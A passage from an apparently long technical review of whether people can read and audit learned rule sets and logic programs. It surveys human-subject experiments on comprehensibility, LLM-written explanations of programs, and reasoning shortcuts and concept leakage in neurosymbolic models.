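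Tables can grow faster than the other forms. The full table for the loan list has only 32 rows, but one for 20 yes-or-no tests would have more than a million. Merging rows that give the same answer can make a table much smaller, but how much smaller depends on the policy. The form that people read best in a small experiment may therefore be a poor choice for a large model.

Lage and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which Himabindu Lakkaraju, Stephen Bach and Jure Leskovec compared a rule set with a decision list. They recruited 47 students from a data-mining course at Stanford and showed each student one of the two models, both learned from medical records. In ten of the questions, students judged whether a few facts were enough to be certain of a diagnosis, for example whether a patient who smokes and has a respiratory illness must have lung cancer according to the model. In two more,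 they described in plain language everyone the model would diagnose with a particular disease.

Students who saw the rule set were faster and more accurate. The questions were well chosen. Asking whether some facts guarantee an answer is the sufficiency test behind abductive explanations, and a list makes that test harder because its rules don't state their exceptions. Asking students to describe everyone with a disease also comes closer to testing whether they understand the whole model than any task in the alien experiments.

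But the rule set and the list were different models, not one model written in two ways. The rule set had 12 rules with about three conditions each. The list had 11 rules, which averaged more than eight conditions each when counting those in the earlier rules a reader has to eliminate first, and it never predicted two of the six diseases. Lakkaraju and colleagues had also designed their learner to produce short rules with little overlap. The experiment is good evidence that their rule sets are easier to use than that kind of list, but it doesn't separate the effect of dropping the order from the effect of having less to read.

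### When readers prefer more

Some studies, however, seem to show people preferring more detail. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe one from 2011 in which Hiva Allahyari and Niklas Lavesson asked 100 students to compare pairs of trees and rule sets. The students found smaller models more understandable for a dataset about contact lenses, which they probably knew little about, but favoured larger ones for a dataset about labour agreements, which Allahyari and Lavesson expected them to know more about. The researchers thought that the additional steps and attributes might have helped students follow the decision. In a 1993 study by Igor Kononenko, doctors rejected rules from a decision tree because they were too short, and preferred a display that gave a weight to every attribute, for or against the diagnosis.

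Fürnkranz and colleagues then ran their own test with 390 crowdworkers, who made nearly 3,000 judgments. They used machine learning to produce 158 pairs of rules about traffic accidents, quality of life in cities, film ratings and poisonous mushrooms. Each pair contained a short rule and a longer one that applied to a similar number of cases. The workers said which rule seemed more plausible and how strongly they preferred it. The researchers told them they didn't have to check whether the rules were correct.

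In the first 1,002 judgments, workers tended to prefer the longer rule for cities and mushrooms, and length made no significant difference for traffic or films. Some workers may have misread "and", since "friends and colleagues" in ordinary English includes people who are only one or the other. When Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the test with workers who had passed questions on the logical meaning of "and", the preference for longer rules was no longer significant for cities but remained for mushrooms.

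Two of their mushroom lists show why a longer rule can be appealing. Both pick out the same 3,916 poisonous mushrooms in the data without error. One has eleven rules with 13 conditions in total, and its first rule is that a mushroom with a foul odour is poisonous. The other has seven rules with 35 conditions, and its first rule requires a white veil, close gills, no bruises, a single ring and a silky stalk above the ring. The long rule sounds like a description from a field guide, but the short one is much quicker to use. "Larger" is also ambiguous here, since the list with fewer rules has almost three times as many conditions.

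These results don't really conflict with those of Lage and Huysmans, because the experiments measured different things. Fürnkranz and colleagues call a model more *comprehensible* than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, and more *plausible* if people are more likely to accept it. Their example is a model in which the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones, which anyone could apply perfectly but nobody would believe. Lage and colleagues measured speed and accuracy and deliberately removed prior knowledge, so plausibility had no role. The crowdworkers did not have to apply the rules, so they could judge them only by plausibility.

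The distinction matters if experts are expected to catch errors by reading rules. An expert who objects to a rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia does so because the rule sounds implausible. That works when bad rules also sound bad. But the mushroom result suggests that extra conditions can make a rule more convincing without making it more accurate, so a reviewer might accept a long, wrong rule because it sounds sensible and object to a short, correct one.

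In another part of the study, Fürnkranz and colleagues showed workers how many cases each film rule covered and what share of them it got right. Workers preferred rules with a higher share and ignored the number of cases. Someone who does this would prefer a rule that was right in 10 cases out of 10 to one that was right in 950 out of 1,000, although the first result could easily be luck. Learned rule sets often contain many rules based on a handful of cases, so this bias could mislead a reviewer repeatedly.

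### Readable forms in finance and medicine

Two studies from 2026 used learned models from areas where people have to explain decisions. In August, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, started with an equation that predicts loan defaults by multiplying together powers of 42 quantities. They cut it to seven quantities and rewrote it in three simpler ways:

- a *directional rule*, which predicts default when some quantities are high and others low;
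- a *scorecard*, which gives points for each risk condition an applicant meets;
- a *tally*, which counts the conditions.

They did the same for a model of online fraud and showed the results to 36 people, mostly finance professionals and AI researchers.

Between 92% and 100% of answers correctly identified how a given condition affected the prediction, whichever form people saw. Participants rated all three rewritten versions easier than the shortened equation. Finance professionals chose the directional rule for practical use in 57% of cases, while AI researchers chose a scorecard or tally in 72%.

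Nobody in the study saw how well the versions predicted. On a measure of how well a model picks out the loans that default, where random guessing would score 0.10, the shortened equation scored 0.885, the directional rule 0.642, the scorecard 0.329 and the tally 0.300. The AI researchers mostly preferred the versions that had lost most of their predictive power. (The comparison is somewhat unfair to scorecards, because Lumadjeng and colleagues fixed each cut-off at the median instead of choosing the best one.)

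The high comprehension scores also came from an easy question, which tested whether readers knew that a low total payment raises the predicted risk, not whether they could work out the prediction. The classifier combines seven continuous quantities, so a very high value of one can make up for another, but the directional rule reads like a list of seven conditions that must all hold. A reader who took the rule literally would mispredict the outcome for some applicants, and the experiment could not have detected this.

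*Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models* (Umbrico, Bologna and colleagues, September 2026) tested a much larger set of 207 rules, though nobody had to read them all. The rules, extracted from an ensemble of neural networks, predict whether a patient will develop arm swelling after radiotherapy for breast cancer. For each of four patient profiles, 29 people saw the rules that applied, a radar chart of the contributing factors, and a list of those factors with percentages. On average, they rated the interpretability of the rules 2.06 out of 5, the chart 3.45 and the list 3.85. People with AI expertise gave similar ratings to everyone else.

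This result counts against the claim that rules are inherently readable. Even after a computer had selected the relevant rules, people found them hard to follow and preferred a summary without any rules. But Umbrico and colleagues asked only for ratings, so it is not known whether the summaries made people better able to predict or question the model's output. The summaries may also have lost some information. Replacing the ten attributes ranked highest by the new weighting, one after another, lowered the probability of the predicted class by 0.26 on average. The drop was 0.30 when attributes were ranked by how often they appeared in the rules, so the simple count was a slightly better guide to which attributes influenced the model.

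Studies in medical settings often measure which explanations people prefer. In *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion*, participants preferred decision trees to two other kinds of explanation, but the researchers caution that more work is needed to find out whether trees improve understanding or clinical performance.

### From 10 lines to 1,000

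At one second a line, a person could check a case against a thousand-line rule set in about 17 minutes, but the true time could be much shorter or much longer. The estimate is unreliable because Lage and colleagues tested only three lengths, the longest of them 10 lines, and wrote just one rule set by hand for each combination of settings.

Using a large rule set could take less time because people don't have to read it from top to bottom. A loan officer could search for "guarantor", or use software that shows only the rules that apply. Practice would help as well. The crowdworkers had answered at most six practice questions before they started, whereas an underwriter might use the same rules for years and already know why most of them are there.

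Accuracy could be very poor on a large model even though it looks flat between 2 and 10 lines. Suppose a reader has a one-in-a-thousand chance of misreading any given line in a way that changes the answer. Over 10 lines, the reader would make such a mistake about 1% of the time. Lage and colleagues collected roughly 350 to 400 answers for each length in each version, too few to detect a difference that small. Over 1,000 lines, the same reader would make at least one such mistake 63% of the time.

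Questions about how rules interact could get even harder as rule sets grow, because ten rules form 45 pairs and a thousand form 499,500. Someone looking for conflicts between rules, or for a raise that turns an approval into a denial, may have to consider many of these pairs. We can't infer how long that would take from the time people need to find one applicable rule.

It is also unclear how well the results apply to other readers. Lage and colleagues excluded well over half of their recruits. Some were probably clicking through for the money, and others found the logic too difficult. The remaining readers were better than average at following rules, but they weren't specialists who could draw on knowledge of the subject. A doctor might notice a strange medical rule at once, but might also skim a familiar-looking one and miss a wrong condition.

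None of these experiments, including the two from 2026, tested whether people could find an error planted in a rule set. Lage and colleagues left error-finding to future work because it is harder to test under controlled conditions. An error-finding experiment with the loan policy would be fairly simple, though. Researchers could write correct policies with 10, 100 and 1,000 rules, change one rule in each so that a raise can cost an applicant the loan, and give the policies to experienced loan officers along with some unaltered ones. The share of planted errors the officers found, and the number of false alarms they raised, would show how well reading works as an audit and how quickly it becomes less reliable as policies grow.

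## Experiments with people reading logic programs

The rule sets in those experiments described one alien, patient or mushroom at a time. Logic programs take more effort to read because they add relations, recursion and invented predicates. Since 2016, a small group of researchers, mostly at Imperial College London and the University of Bamberg, has tested whether people can follow such programs and whether they learn anything from them.

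### Michie's criteria

The group started from three criteria that the machine learning pioneer Donald Michie proposed in 1988. A *weak* learner makes better predictions as it gets more data. A *strong* learner also expresses what it has learned in symbols. An *ultra-strong* learner teaches people what it has learned, so that they do better at the task than they would after studying the data alone.

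The strong criterion concerns only the form of the output, so an ILP system meets it even if it returns 5,000 clauses that nobody can follow. Only an experiment with people can show that a system is ultra-strong. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) still recommends ultra-strong learning as a central objective for AI systems that do scientific research.

In *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?*, Schmid, Zeller and colleagues modelled their measure of understanding on schoolchildren's reading tests. They defined a program's comprehensibility, for a given group of people, as the average accuracy with which those people classify new cases after studying the program briefly and without looking at it again. This measures how well people predict single outputs, but not whether they can find errors or rule out a class of behaviour.

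### Names and invented predicates

Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), gave students at the University of Osnabrück four short Prolog programs about a family tree. All the students had taken a course in Prolog. The programs defined grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor, but each one called its target predicate `p`, so the students had to work out what it meant. Some versions also used an invented predicate, `p1`, which stands for "parent". With the variables lettered in order of generation, great-grandparent looks like this when it uses `p1`:

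```
p(A,D) :- p1(A,B), p1(B,C), p1(C,D).
p1(A,B) :- father(A,B).
p1(A,B) :- mother(A,B).
```

Without `p1`, the same definition takes eight clauses, one for each combination of fathers and mothers over three generations. Some students saw `father` and `mother`, while others saw `q1` and `q2` and two-letter codes in place of people's names.

The students answered seven questions about each program, such as whether `p` holds between two particular people, and said what they thought `p` meant. The analysis covers 78 of the 87 who took part, leaving out three who did not finish and six who answered "don't know" more than half the time.

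| Program | Students who named it correctly | Their average score (of 7) | Students who named it wrongly | Their average score (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 | 6.68 | 46 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 50 | 6.56 | 23 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 | 6.76 | 18 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 32 | 5.75 | 39 | 3.08 |

Students who named a program correctly scored significantly higher on all four programs. The result for ancestor, the only recursive program, is the most worrying. Guessing every answer would give a score of about three. Students who misnamed the program, often as something too broad such as "related", did no better than that, and another seven who gave no name averaged 2.86. More than half of a group that had studied Prolog therefore understood almost nothing of a program with four clauses.

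Muggleton and colleagues point out that some students may have recognised the predicate because they were already good at working through the program, so it doesn't follow that knowing a name makes a program easier to use. Some students had to name the predicates before answering the questions and others afterwards, and naming them first did not help.

Familiar names in the program itself did seem to help. Average scores on all four programs were higher with `father` and `mother` than with `q1` and `q2`, but the difference was significant only for grandfather, where it was about one and a half questions out of seven. Experience mattered too, as 13 of 16 computer science students at Imperial, who had a stronger background in Prolog, answered every question correctly in a pilot. Some had pencilled in names for the predicates before starting the questions, without being told to.

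The invented predicate had no general benefit. Its clearest effect was on great-grandparent, where it saves five clauses. Among students who saw codes and named the predicates last, it raised scores by an estimated 1.6 questions, but the effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). In grandfather, it lengthens the program from two clauses to three. These results fit the alien experiments, in which separate definitions slowed readers down when they saved little text.

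These conditions also favoured an invented predicate, because everyone knows the word "parent". A learner can just as easily invent a predicate that no language has a word for.

### A rule that students could not find alone

Muggleton and colleagues tested the ultra-strong criterion itself with another 43 students, who also had a good background in Prolog. They disguised the family tree as a chemistry problem. Students saw 21 facts about which substances produce which others in two reactions, `q1` and `q2`, and a few examples of pairs that did or did not count as "exothermic". An ILP system called Metagol learned a program of four rules from the same examples. With its variables renamed, it reads:

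```
exothermic(A,C) :- q1(A,B), q1(B,C).
exothermic(A,C) :- q1(A,B), q2(B,C).
exothermic(A,C) :- q2(A,B), q2(B,C).
exothermic(A,C) :- q2(A,B), q1(B,C).
```

The program defines a pair of substances as exothermic if two reactions in a row, of either kind, lead from one to the other. It is the grandparent program with the names changed.

Twenty-two students first tried to work out the rule for themselves. Thirteen wrote something down, and one got it right. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new pairs. After they saw Metagol's rules, they averaged 5.24 on a similar set of questions. A separate group of 21 students saw the rules without attempting the problem first and averaged 4.33, which was not significantly different.

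The fairest estimate of the benefit compares the scores of 1.76 and 4.33, because neither group had practised on such questions before. The difference is still large, at more than one standard deviation, but the low starting score probably exaggerates it. Guessing would have earned about three points, so many of the students who had only the examples must have chosen "don't know", which earned nothing.

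The experiment is good evidence that people can get information from a learned program that they would almost never find in the data. It is weaker evidence that people read such programs well. Students who knew Prolog and had a correct four-clause program still got 25% of the answers wrong in one group and 38% in the other.

### A game strategy that helped and harmed

A correct explanation can also make people perform worse. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, define the effect of an explanation as the accuracy of people who study it minus the accuracy of people who study only examples, and they call the explanation harmful if the result is negative.

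Their ILP system, MIPlain, learned to win at noughts and crosses. It could use a predicate that counts a player's *pairs*, meaning two of the player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. This is what it learned about winning in two moves, with clearer variable names:

```
win_2(Board,Next) :- move(Board,Next), win_2_1(Next).
win_2_1(Board) :- number_of_pairs(Board,x,2), number_of_pairs(Board,o,0).
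```

The player should make a move that creates two pairs and leaves the opponent with none, because the opponent can block only one of the two pairs. To win in three moves, the player makes one pair, waits for the opponent to block it, and then creates two. The three-move strategy has seven clauses when written out in full.

Three trials with this game, on Imperial undergraduates, pupils at a German middle school and crowdworkers, showed no consistent effect. Ai and colleagues thought that the adults already knew the game too well to improve much and that the explanations overwhelmed the pupils. So they disguised it as a game about capturing islands and resources, in which the winning combinations no longer form straight lines.

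Ninety crowdworkers played the new version. The analysis covers the 58 whose starting scores were close to average, 29 with explanations and 29 without. Both groups practised on example positions and found out which moves were right. The group with explanations also saw pictures and English sentences that the researchers had adapted by hand from MIPlain's program, so no participant read Prolog.

The explanations made no difference on positions that a player could win in one move. On two-move positions, the group that received explanations did better than the other group (p = 0.028). On three-move positions, the two groups performed equally well at first, but the group that received explanations got worse after receiving them (p = 0.005).

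The evidence for harm is stronger than the evidence for benefit. Because there are three kinds of position to compare, a standard correction for multiple tests requires a p-value below about 0.017, and only the harmful effect meets it. The three earlier trials seem to weaken the evidence for benefit further. Ai and colleagues also tested students at Bamberg, but after the same selection only seven students with explanations and two without remained.

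They think partial learning caused the harm. A player who remembers to make one pair but forgets what comes next may abandon a sound instinct for an incomplete plan.

### The cognitive window

From these results, Ai and colleagues propose a *cognitive window*, a range of complexity within which an explanation can help. The upper limit depends on how much people can learn. They treat a learner as someone searching through possible programs. If a program has n clauses and uses p predicates, and each clause follows one of m templates with at most j conditions, the number of candidates is roughly

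m^n × p^((1+j)n).

On this account, an explanation does harm when there are more candidate programs than its readers can search. MIPlain used four templates, two basic predicates and at most two conditions per clause. That gives about a thousand candidate programs with two clauses, a million with four and 34 billion with seven.

The window also excludes explanations of rules that take at least as much effort to apply as solving the problem from basic knowledge. Ai and colleagues estimate this effort by running the program and counting the symbols in everything it has to keep track of. For example, a noughts-and-crosses board counts as 10 symbols, and finding one legal move from it counts as 34. The learned rule for winning in one move is "make a move that wins", which saves no work, and explaining it had no measurable benefit.

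To find the upper limit, Ai and colleagues asked 30 crowdworkers and 13 students to describe their strategies in writing. They concluded that, for the three-move strategy, crowdworkers struggled to describe more than about two clauses and students more than about four. Both limits are well below the seven or so items that Rudin thinks people can handle. The design of an early ILP system for chess endgames was also based on that figure, and allowed about seven clauses per definition.

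The estimate is uncertain because people can often use a strategy that they can't describe. Even for the two-move strategy, which the explanations seemed to improve, only 2 of 37 written answers from crowdworkers with explanations described it well. The game results fit any limit from two to six clauses, since a two-clause strategy helped and a seven-clause strategy did harm. The longer strategy also requires a player to look further ahead, which alone may have caused the harm.

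### Teaching a program in parts

If people can take in only a few clauses at once, it might help to teach a longer program in pieces. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) tried this with merge sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly merging shorter sorted lists. Their ILP system needed five clauses to define sorting from scratch, but only three once it had learned a predicate for merging.

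Participants put pieces of fruit in order of weight, using a balance scale to compare two at a time. About half learned merging before sorting, and the rest learned sorting first. Some participants in each group also saw explanations of the learned rules for merging. The analysis covers the 79 of 124 crowdworkers who scored close to average on a reasoning test.

People who learned merging first were significantly better at sorting (p = 0.001). The explanations did not significantly affect how well people merged or sorted. The experiment supports teaching ideas in a sensible order, which doesn't require a learned program. Some of the benefit may be due to memory, since people who learned sorting first had to learn merging before they took the sorting test. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't fully rule out such effects.

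Ai and colleagues found more encouraging results in how people sorted. They compared the order in which each person weighed the fruit with the comparisons made by 24 versions of standard sorting algorithms. Among the 20 people who learned merging first and saw explanations, the number who used something like quicksort, an efficient algorithm, rose from 7 in training to 13 in the test. They consider this a benefit of the explanations.

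But the explanations were about merging, and the people who moved towards merge sort had learned merging first *without* them. In that group, merge sort rose from 2 of 20 people to 9. The paper also highlights the most striking change in each group, which makes it easy to mistake chance for a pattern.

### Explanations written by language models

In the game and sorting experiments, researchers had to write templates for turning programs into English, which would be slow for a program with hundreds of clauses. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) used language models to do the translation instead. Their ILP system learned how to choose the most informative test for finding a faulty part in an electrical circuit, the one that comes closest to splitting the possible faults in half. The learned program has five predicates, each building on earlier ones.

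Two language models trained on code described the program in English, and another model combined their descriptions into one explanation. Three models acting as judges rated the combined explanations above the handmade templates from the game and sorting experiments.

The human trial included 150 people, and the analysis covers 144 of them. Forty learned from practice problems alone, 62 from practice problems and explanations from the language models, and 42 from practice problems and short explanations by an expert. They then chose tests for circuits and for two related problems: finding a clog in a system of water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list.

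The planned analysis found no significant difference between the three groups on circuits (p = 0.32), pipes (p = 0.85) or lists (p = 0.41). The type of explanation accounted for about 1.6%, 0.2% and 1.2% of the variation in people's ranks on the three problems. Dividing the same people into three groups at random would account for about 1.4% on average.

Larger effects appeared only in subgroups. Among the 56 people who did best on their first problem, those given expert explanations scored about one standard deviation higher on circuits than those who taught themselves (d = 1.08, p = 0.046), but those given the language models' explanations did not (p = 0.75). Ai and colleagues call these analyses exploratory. They also divided people by reading time and looked separately at difficult problems, and with so many ways to split 144 people, a few differences are likely to arise by chance.

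Ai and colleagues suspect that the language models' explanations were too long. The expert's advice for choosing a test was to compare the two groups of possible faults that each test would leave and pick the test whose smaller group is largest. The language model's version gave four named strategies and then five steps for applying them.

Length may not have been the only problem, because one of the language models' explanations appears to misread the program. The learned predicate `exclusively_powers` identifies parts whose whole output flows through the point being tested, and the expert described it that way. The language model instead described parts that get all their power from that point, which are on the other side of it. "A exclusively powers B" can mean either that A powers nothing else or that nothing else powers B. The researchers had checked the language model's explanation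 by hand and judged it correct.

The model judges also missed errors. They gave scores of 8, 6 and 9 to an explanation whose method does not work for circuits in general, as Ai and colleagues point out. An auditor who relied on a language model to explain a large program could therefore get a clear, highly rated explanation that misdescribes what the program does.

The same doubt applies to using language models to name invented predicates. In *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (2025), several models suggest names for unnamed predicates and model judges rank the suggestions. The researchers had replaced known names, such as `coauthors`, with placeholders, so the suggestions could be compared with the original names. A predicate invented by a learner has no original name, so there would be only the judges' scores, and in the circuit trial those scores did not predict whether people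 learned anything.

### How far the results extend

The programs in these experiments were very small. The longest family-tree program had eight clauses, the chemistry program had four and the game strategy had seven. By comparison, the Prolog list for LunarLander had about 300.

People read Prolog only in the family-tree and chemistry experiments; participants in the other experiments saw English or pictures. Except in the pilot, the Prolog readers were all students at one university who had already studied the language. Every learned program was correct, so a reader who trusted it without checking could score as well as one who checked it.

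The series supports Michie's idea for short programs, mainly through the chemistry experiment, where students learned from four clauses a relation that only one of them had found alone. The experiments do not test whether people can understand a program of realistic size. Teaching a program in parts might help, but the LunarLander list would take 75 lessons at four clauses each.

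## Tests of whether predicates mean what their names say

Students who read the family-tree programs could trust that `father` meant "father", because a person had written down who was whose father. In many neurosymbolic systems, a neural network determines whether a predicate is true, and the predicate's name plays no part in training. A short, correct rule such as "if there is a pedestrian or a red light, stop" can then mislead readers, because the network may classify pedestrians as red lights.

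### Right answers from wrong predicates

Suppose a network looks at pictures of two handwritten bits and decides whether each is a 0 or a 1. A fixed rule then computes their XOR, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. The training data give the correct XOR for each pair of pictures but don't say what the individual bits are. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, point out that the network can learn to read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0:

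| Bits in the pictures | Network's reading | XOR of the reading | Correct XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every answer is right and every bit is wrong. More pictures wouldn't help, since the table already covers every possible pair.

Whether the swap goes unnoticed depends on the rule. If the system had to add the bits, it would read two 0s as two 1s and answer 2 instead of 0. A third bit would also expose the swap, because the XOR of three 0s is 0 and the XOR of three 1s is 1.

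*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) calls a solution a *reasoning shortcut* if it fits the training answers as well as any solution could, but its concepts (the predicates that the network evaluates) don't match the true ones. Measuring accuracy on the answers therefore can't reveal a shortcut.

A shortcut does no harm if people want only accurate answers that obey the rules, but it causes problems when they read the explanation or reuse the concepts. A car that classifies pedestrians as red lights stops correctly for a pedestrian but reports a red light that isn't there. If engineers reuse its network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive at pedestrians. A solver could prove that the car stops whenever `pedestrian` is true, but the proof would not guarantee that it stops for actual pedestrians.

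### McDermott's G0034

The worry is much older than these systems. In his 1976 essay *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised researchers for giving parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND or GOAL. He wrote that such a researcher is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question" (quoted in Mitchell, 2021, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*). He advised renaming the main loop G0034 and seeing whether anyone still believed that it implemented some part of understanding.

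McDermott called these names "wishful mnemonics". According to a summary by Paine (2009), McDermott spent three pages of *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* on the abuse of "is a", a label that programmers put on links between concepts, and admitted to making the same mistakes.

The renaming test works well on the driving rule, which becomes "if G0034 or G0035, stop". Neither that rule nor a set of training images labelled "stop" and "go" determines which symbol should stand for pedestrians. The reader could tell only from the English names. By this standard, an invented predicate called `inv_1` is safer than a neural predicate called `pedestrian`, because the reader knows that the meaning of `inv_1` still has to be worked out. Familiar names seemed to help students follow the family-tree programs, so readers probably find wrong names persuasive too.

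### Counting the shortcuts

Marconato and colleagues showed how to count a task's shortcuts before training a network. Let g be a true combination of concepts, such as "pedestrian, no red light", and let α(g) be the combination that the network reports. A mapping α fits the data if the rule gives the same answer for α(g) as for g, for every g in the training data. One such mapping is correct, and all the others are shortcuts.

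Shortcuts are easy to count if every combination occurs and the network can learn any mapping. When n combinations lead to the same answer, the network can map each of them to any of the n, which gives n^n possibilities, and the product over all the answers is the total number of mappings that fit. In the driving rule, three combinations lead to "stop" and one to "go", so 3³ × 1¹ = 27 mappings fit, and 26 of them are shortcuts. XOR has 15 shortcuts with two bits and 65,535 with three. For a real driving dataset with 21 concepts, Marconato and colleagues' formula gives about 10^903.

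These counts don't measure how likely a network is to learn a shortcut, and the network's design can greatly reduce them. If the same network has to read each bit separately, it has only four options, because it can read a 0 as either value and a 1 as either value. With two bits, the swap is the only shortcut left, and with three there are none.

Marconato and colleagues describe a simple test for networks of this kind, due to Wang and colleagues (2023). A task passes if different values always give different answers when every position holds the same value. XOR of two bits fails because 0, 0 and 1, 1 both give 0. Adding two digits passes because doubling different digits always gives different sums. When a task with two inputs passes, the error rate on the concepts is at most roughly proportional to the square root of the error rate on the answers. This guarantee is loose, since a network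 that gets 1% of the answers wrong could still get something like 10% of the digits wrong.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, and some symmetries are more complex than swapping two values. Suppose a system reads two dials, each numbered 0 to 3, and the answer is the difference between them, wrapping from 3 back to 0. Adding 1 to every reading preserves every answer, but no swap of two numbers does. Checking only for swaps would therefore miss this shortcut.

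### What trained systems learned

Marconato and colleagues then tested three ways of combining neural networks with logic. DeepProbLog extends ProbLog with predicates whose probabilities come from a neural network. The Semantic Loss penalises a network for outputs that break the rules. Logic Tensor Networks also penalise broken rules, but measure violations by degrees of truth.

The first tasks were three-bit XOR and the addition of two handwritten digits, with every combination present in training. For each method and task, the researchers trained models until they had 30 that fitted the data almost perfectly. All of the XOR models had learned shortcuts. On addition, the share was 96.7% with DeepProbLog, 82.9% with the Semantic Loss and 100% with Logic Tensor Networks. None of the models learned shortcuts when the network had to process each bit or digit separately.

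Reading each digit separately was not enough to learn the right digits when the training data left out most combinations. In the next task, the training data contained only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, and none paired an even digit with an odd one. The even pairs were 0 and 6, 2 and 8, 4 and 6, and 4 and 8, in either order. A network that reads 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 1, 3, 5, 5 and 7 gets all of these sums right. The three methods had F1 scores of 85 to 99 out of 100 on the sums and below 1 on the digits.

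The driving task used frames from real dashcam videos. DeepProbLog had to predict four actions (move forward, stop, turn left, turn right) by way of the 21 concepts, such as `red_light` and `road_clear`. These are average F1 scores over ten runs:

| Training | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct actions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Actions, plus a penalty for using few concept values | 72.1 | 48.1 |
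| Actions and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Actions, concept labels and the penalty | 68.3 | 61.7 |

Without concept labels, the system predicted actions slightly better and concepts much worse. For some actions, it output the same combination of concepts whatever was in the scene, so its explanation would never have changed.

Shortcuts don't explain the whole gap between 39.4 and 100, because even a system trained on concept labels reached only about 60. Some of the labels were poor, marking the concepts needed for a left turn as absent in many frames where turning left was the correct action. The 21 points gained from concept labels are a better estimate of how much training on actions alone lowers the score.

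The problem also occurs in other tasks. Marconato and colleagues cite 2024 work by Bortolotti and colleagues, who built the rsbench benchmark, as showing shortcuts in a variety of neurosymbolic tasks. Marconato and colleagues also say it is difficult to gauge how often shortcuts occur in real applications, where the true concepts are usually unknown.

### Remedies and how well they work

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts, but labelling 21 concepts in 16,000 frames takes a lot of work, so it would be useful to know how few labels are enough. In the task with even and odd pairs, labelling just 4 and 9 should be enough in principle. If the network reads 4 correctly, it can only get the sums right by also reading 6 and 8 correctly, and then 0 and 2. Labelling 9 does the same for the odd digits.

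In practice, Marconato and colleagues found that labels for 4 and 9 did little on their own. The F1 score on the digits was 0.1 for DeepProbLog, 21.5 for the Semantic Loss and 0.2 for Logic Tensor Networks. Adding the penalty for using few concept values raised these scores to 88.0, 41.5 and 98.6. Eliminating every shortcut in theory therefore doesn't ensure that training will find the correct solution.

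Recent work tries to make better use of a few labels. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses one labelled image per digit as an anchor, so the network must match new images to the anchors and can't choose freely among readings that give the right sums. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) also relies on such prototypes. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) ties each network output to exactly one logical statement, which significantly reduced shortcuts on variants of the digit tasks compared with methods that pass soft probabilities to the logic. Handwritten digits are an easy case for all three, though, because one 4 looks much like another, whereas a single picture of a pedestrian would be a much weaker anchor.

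Training a model on several tasks at once can rule out shortcuts, because a shortcut that works for one rule often fails for another. In another experiment, Marconato and colleagues gave models only the digit pairs 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. A network that reads 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 0, 1 and 4 gets all three sums right, but gives 1 instead of 0 as the product of 0 and 2. Models trained only on sums scored 0 on reading the digits, those trained only on products scored between 38 and 78, and those trained on both scored between 98 and 100.

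This is an impressive result without any concept labels, but it requires a second task that distinguishes the concepts the first task treats alike. In driving, an emergency rule that treats red lights and pedestrians differently would work, provided the training data include emergencies.

**Uncertainty estimates.** A system could also flag the concepts that its training doesn't determine. In two-bit XOR, the training data fits both readings of the bits equally well, so a network should give each bit a 50% chance of being 0. The 2025 overview by Marconato and colleagues treats this uncertainty as a mixture of the possible solutions, which an ensemble of networks can approximate. If the networks disagree about `red_light` and agree about `green_light`, people know to label `red_light` first. But an ensemble won't reveal a shortcut that all of its networks have learned.

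Standard systems have difficulty representing this uncertainty. When two bits match, their XOR is 0, and the network should assign equal probability to both being 0 and both being 1. But DeepProbLog and the Semantic Loss usually treat concepts as independent. If each bit independently has a 50% chance of being 0, the XOR is wrong half the time, so training pushes the network towards confidence in one reading, whether or not that reading is correct.

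The penalty in the driving experiment is related to these methods but cruder. It rewards a network for using all the concept values about equally often, but doesn't flag doubtful cases. It raised the concept score by about nine points without lowering the action score. On the even and odd pairs, it helped only Logic Tensor Networks, whose score on the digits rose from 0.3 to 53.9.

### Scores that carry more than the concept

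Even a network trained on concept labels, with perfect accuracy on them, can use a concept to pass on something else. A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts named concepts, then predicts the answer from its concept scores. Suppose a lender's model gives these scores for `has_guarantor`:

| Applicant | Will repay | Will default |
|---|---|---|
| Has a guarantor | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Has no guarantor | 0.2 | 0.1 |

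With a cut-off at 0.5, the model correctly predicts whether each borrower has a guarantor. But one can also tell from the exact score who will repay, even if having a guarantor makes no difference to repayment. Researchers call this *leakage*. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) points out that one can't read a leaking score as the probability that the concept is present.

Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't make the model perform worse. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) therefore trains two simple classifiers, one on the true concepts and one on the predicted concepts. If the second does better, the predicted concepts must contain information that the true concepts don't.

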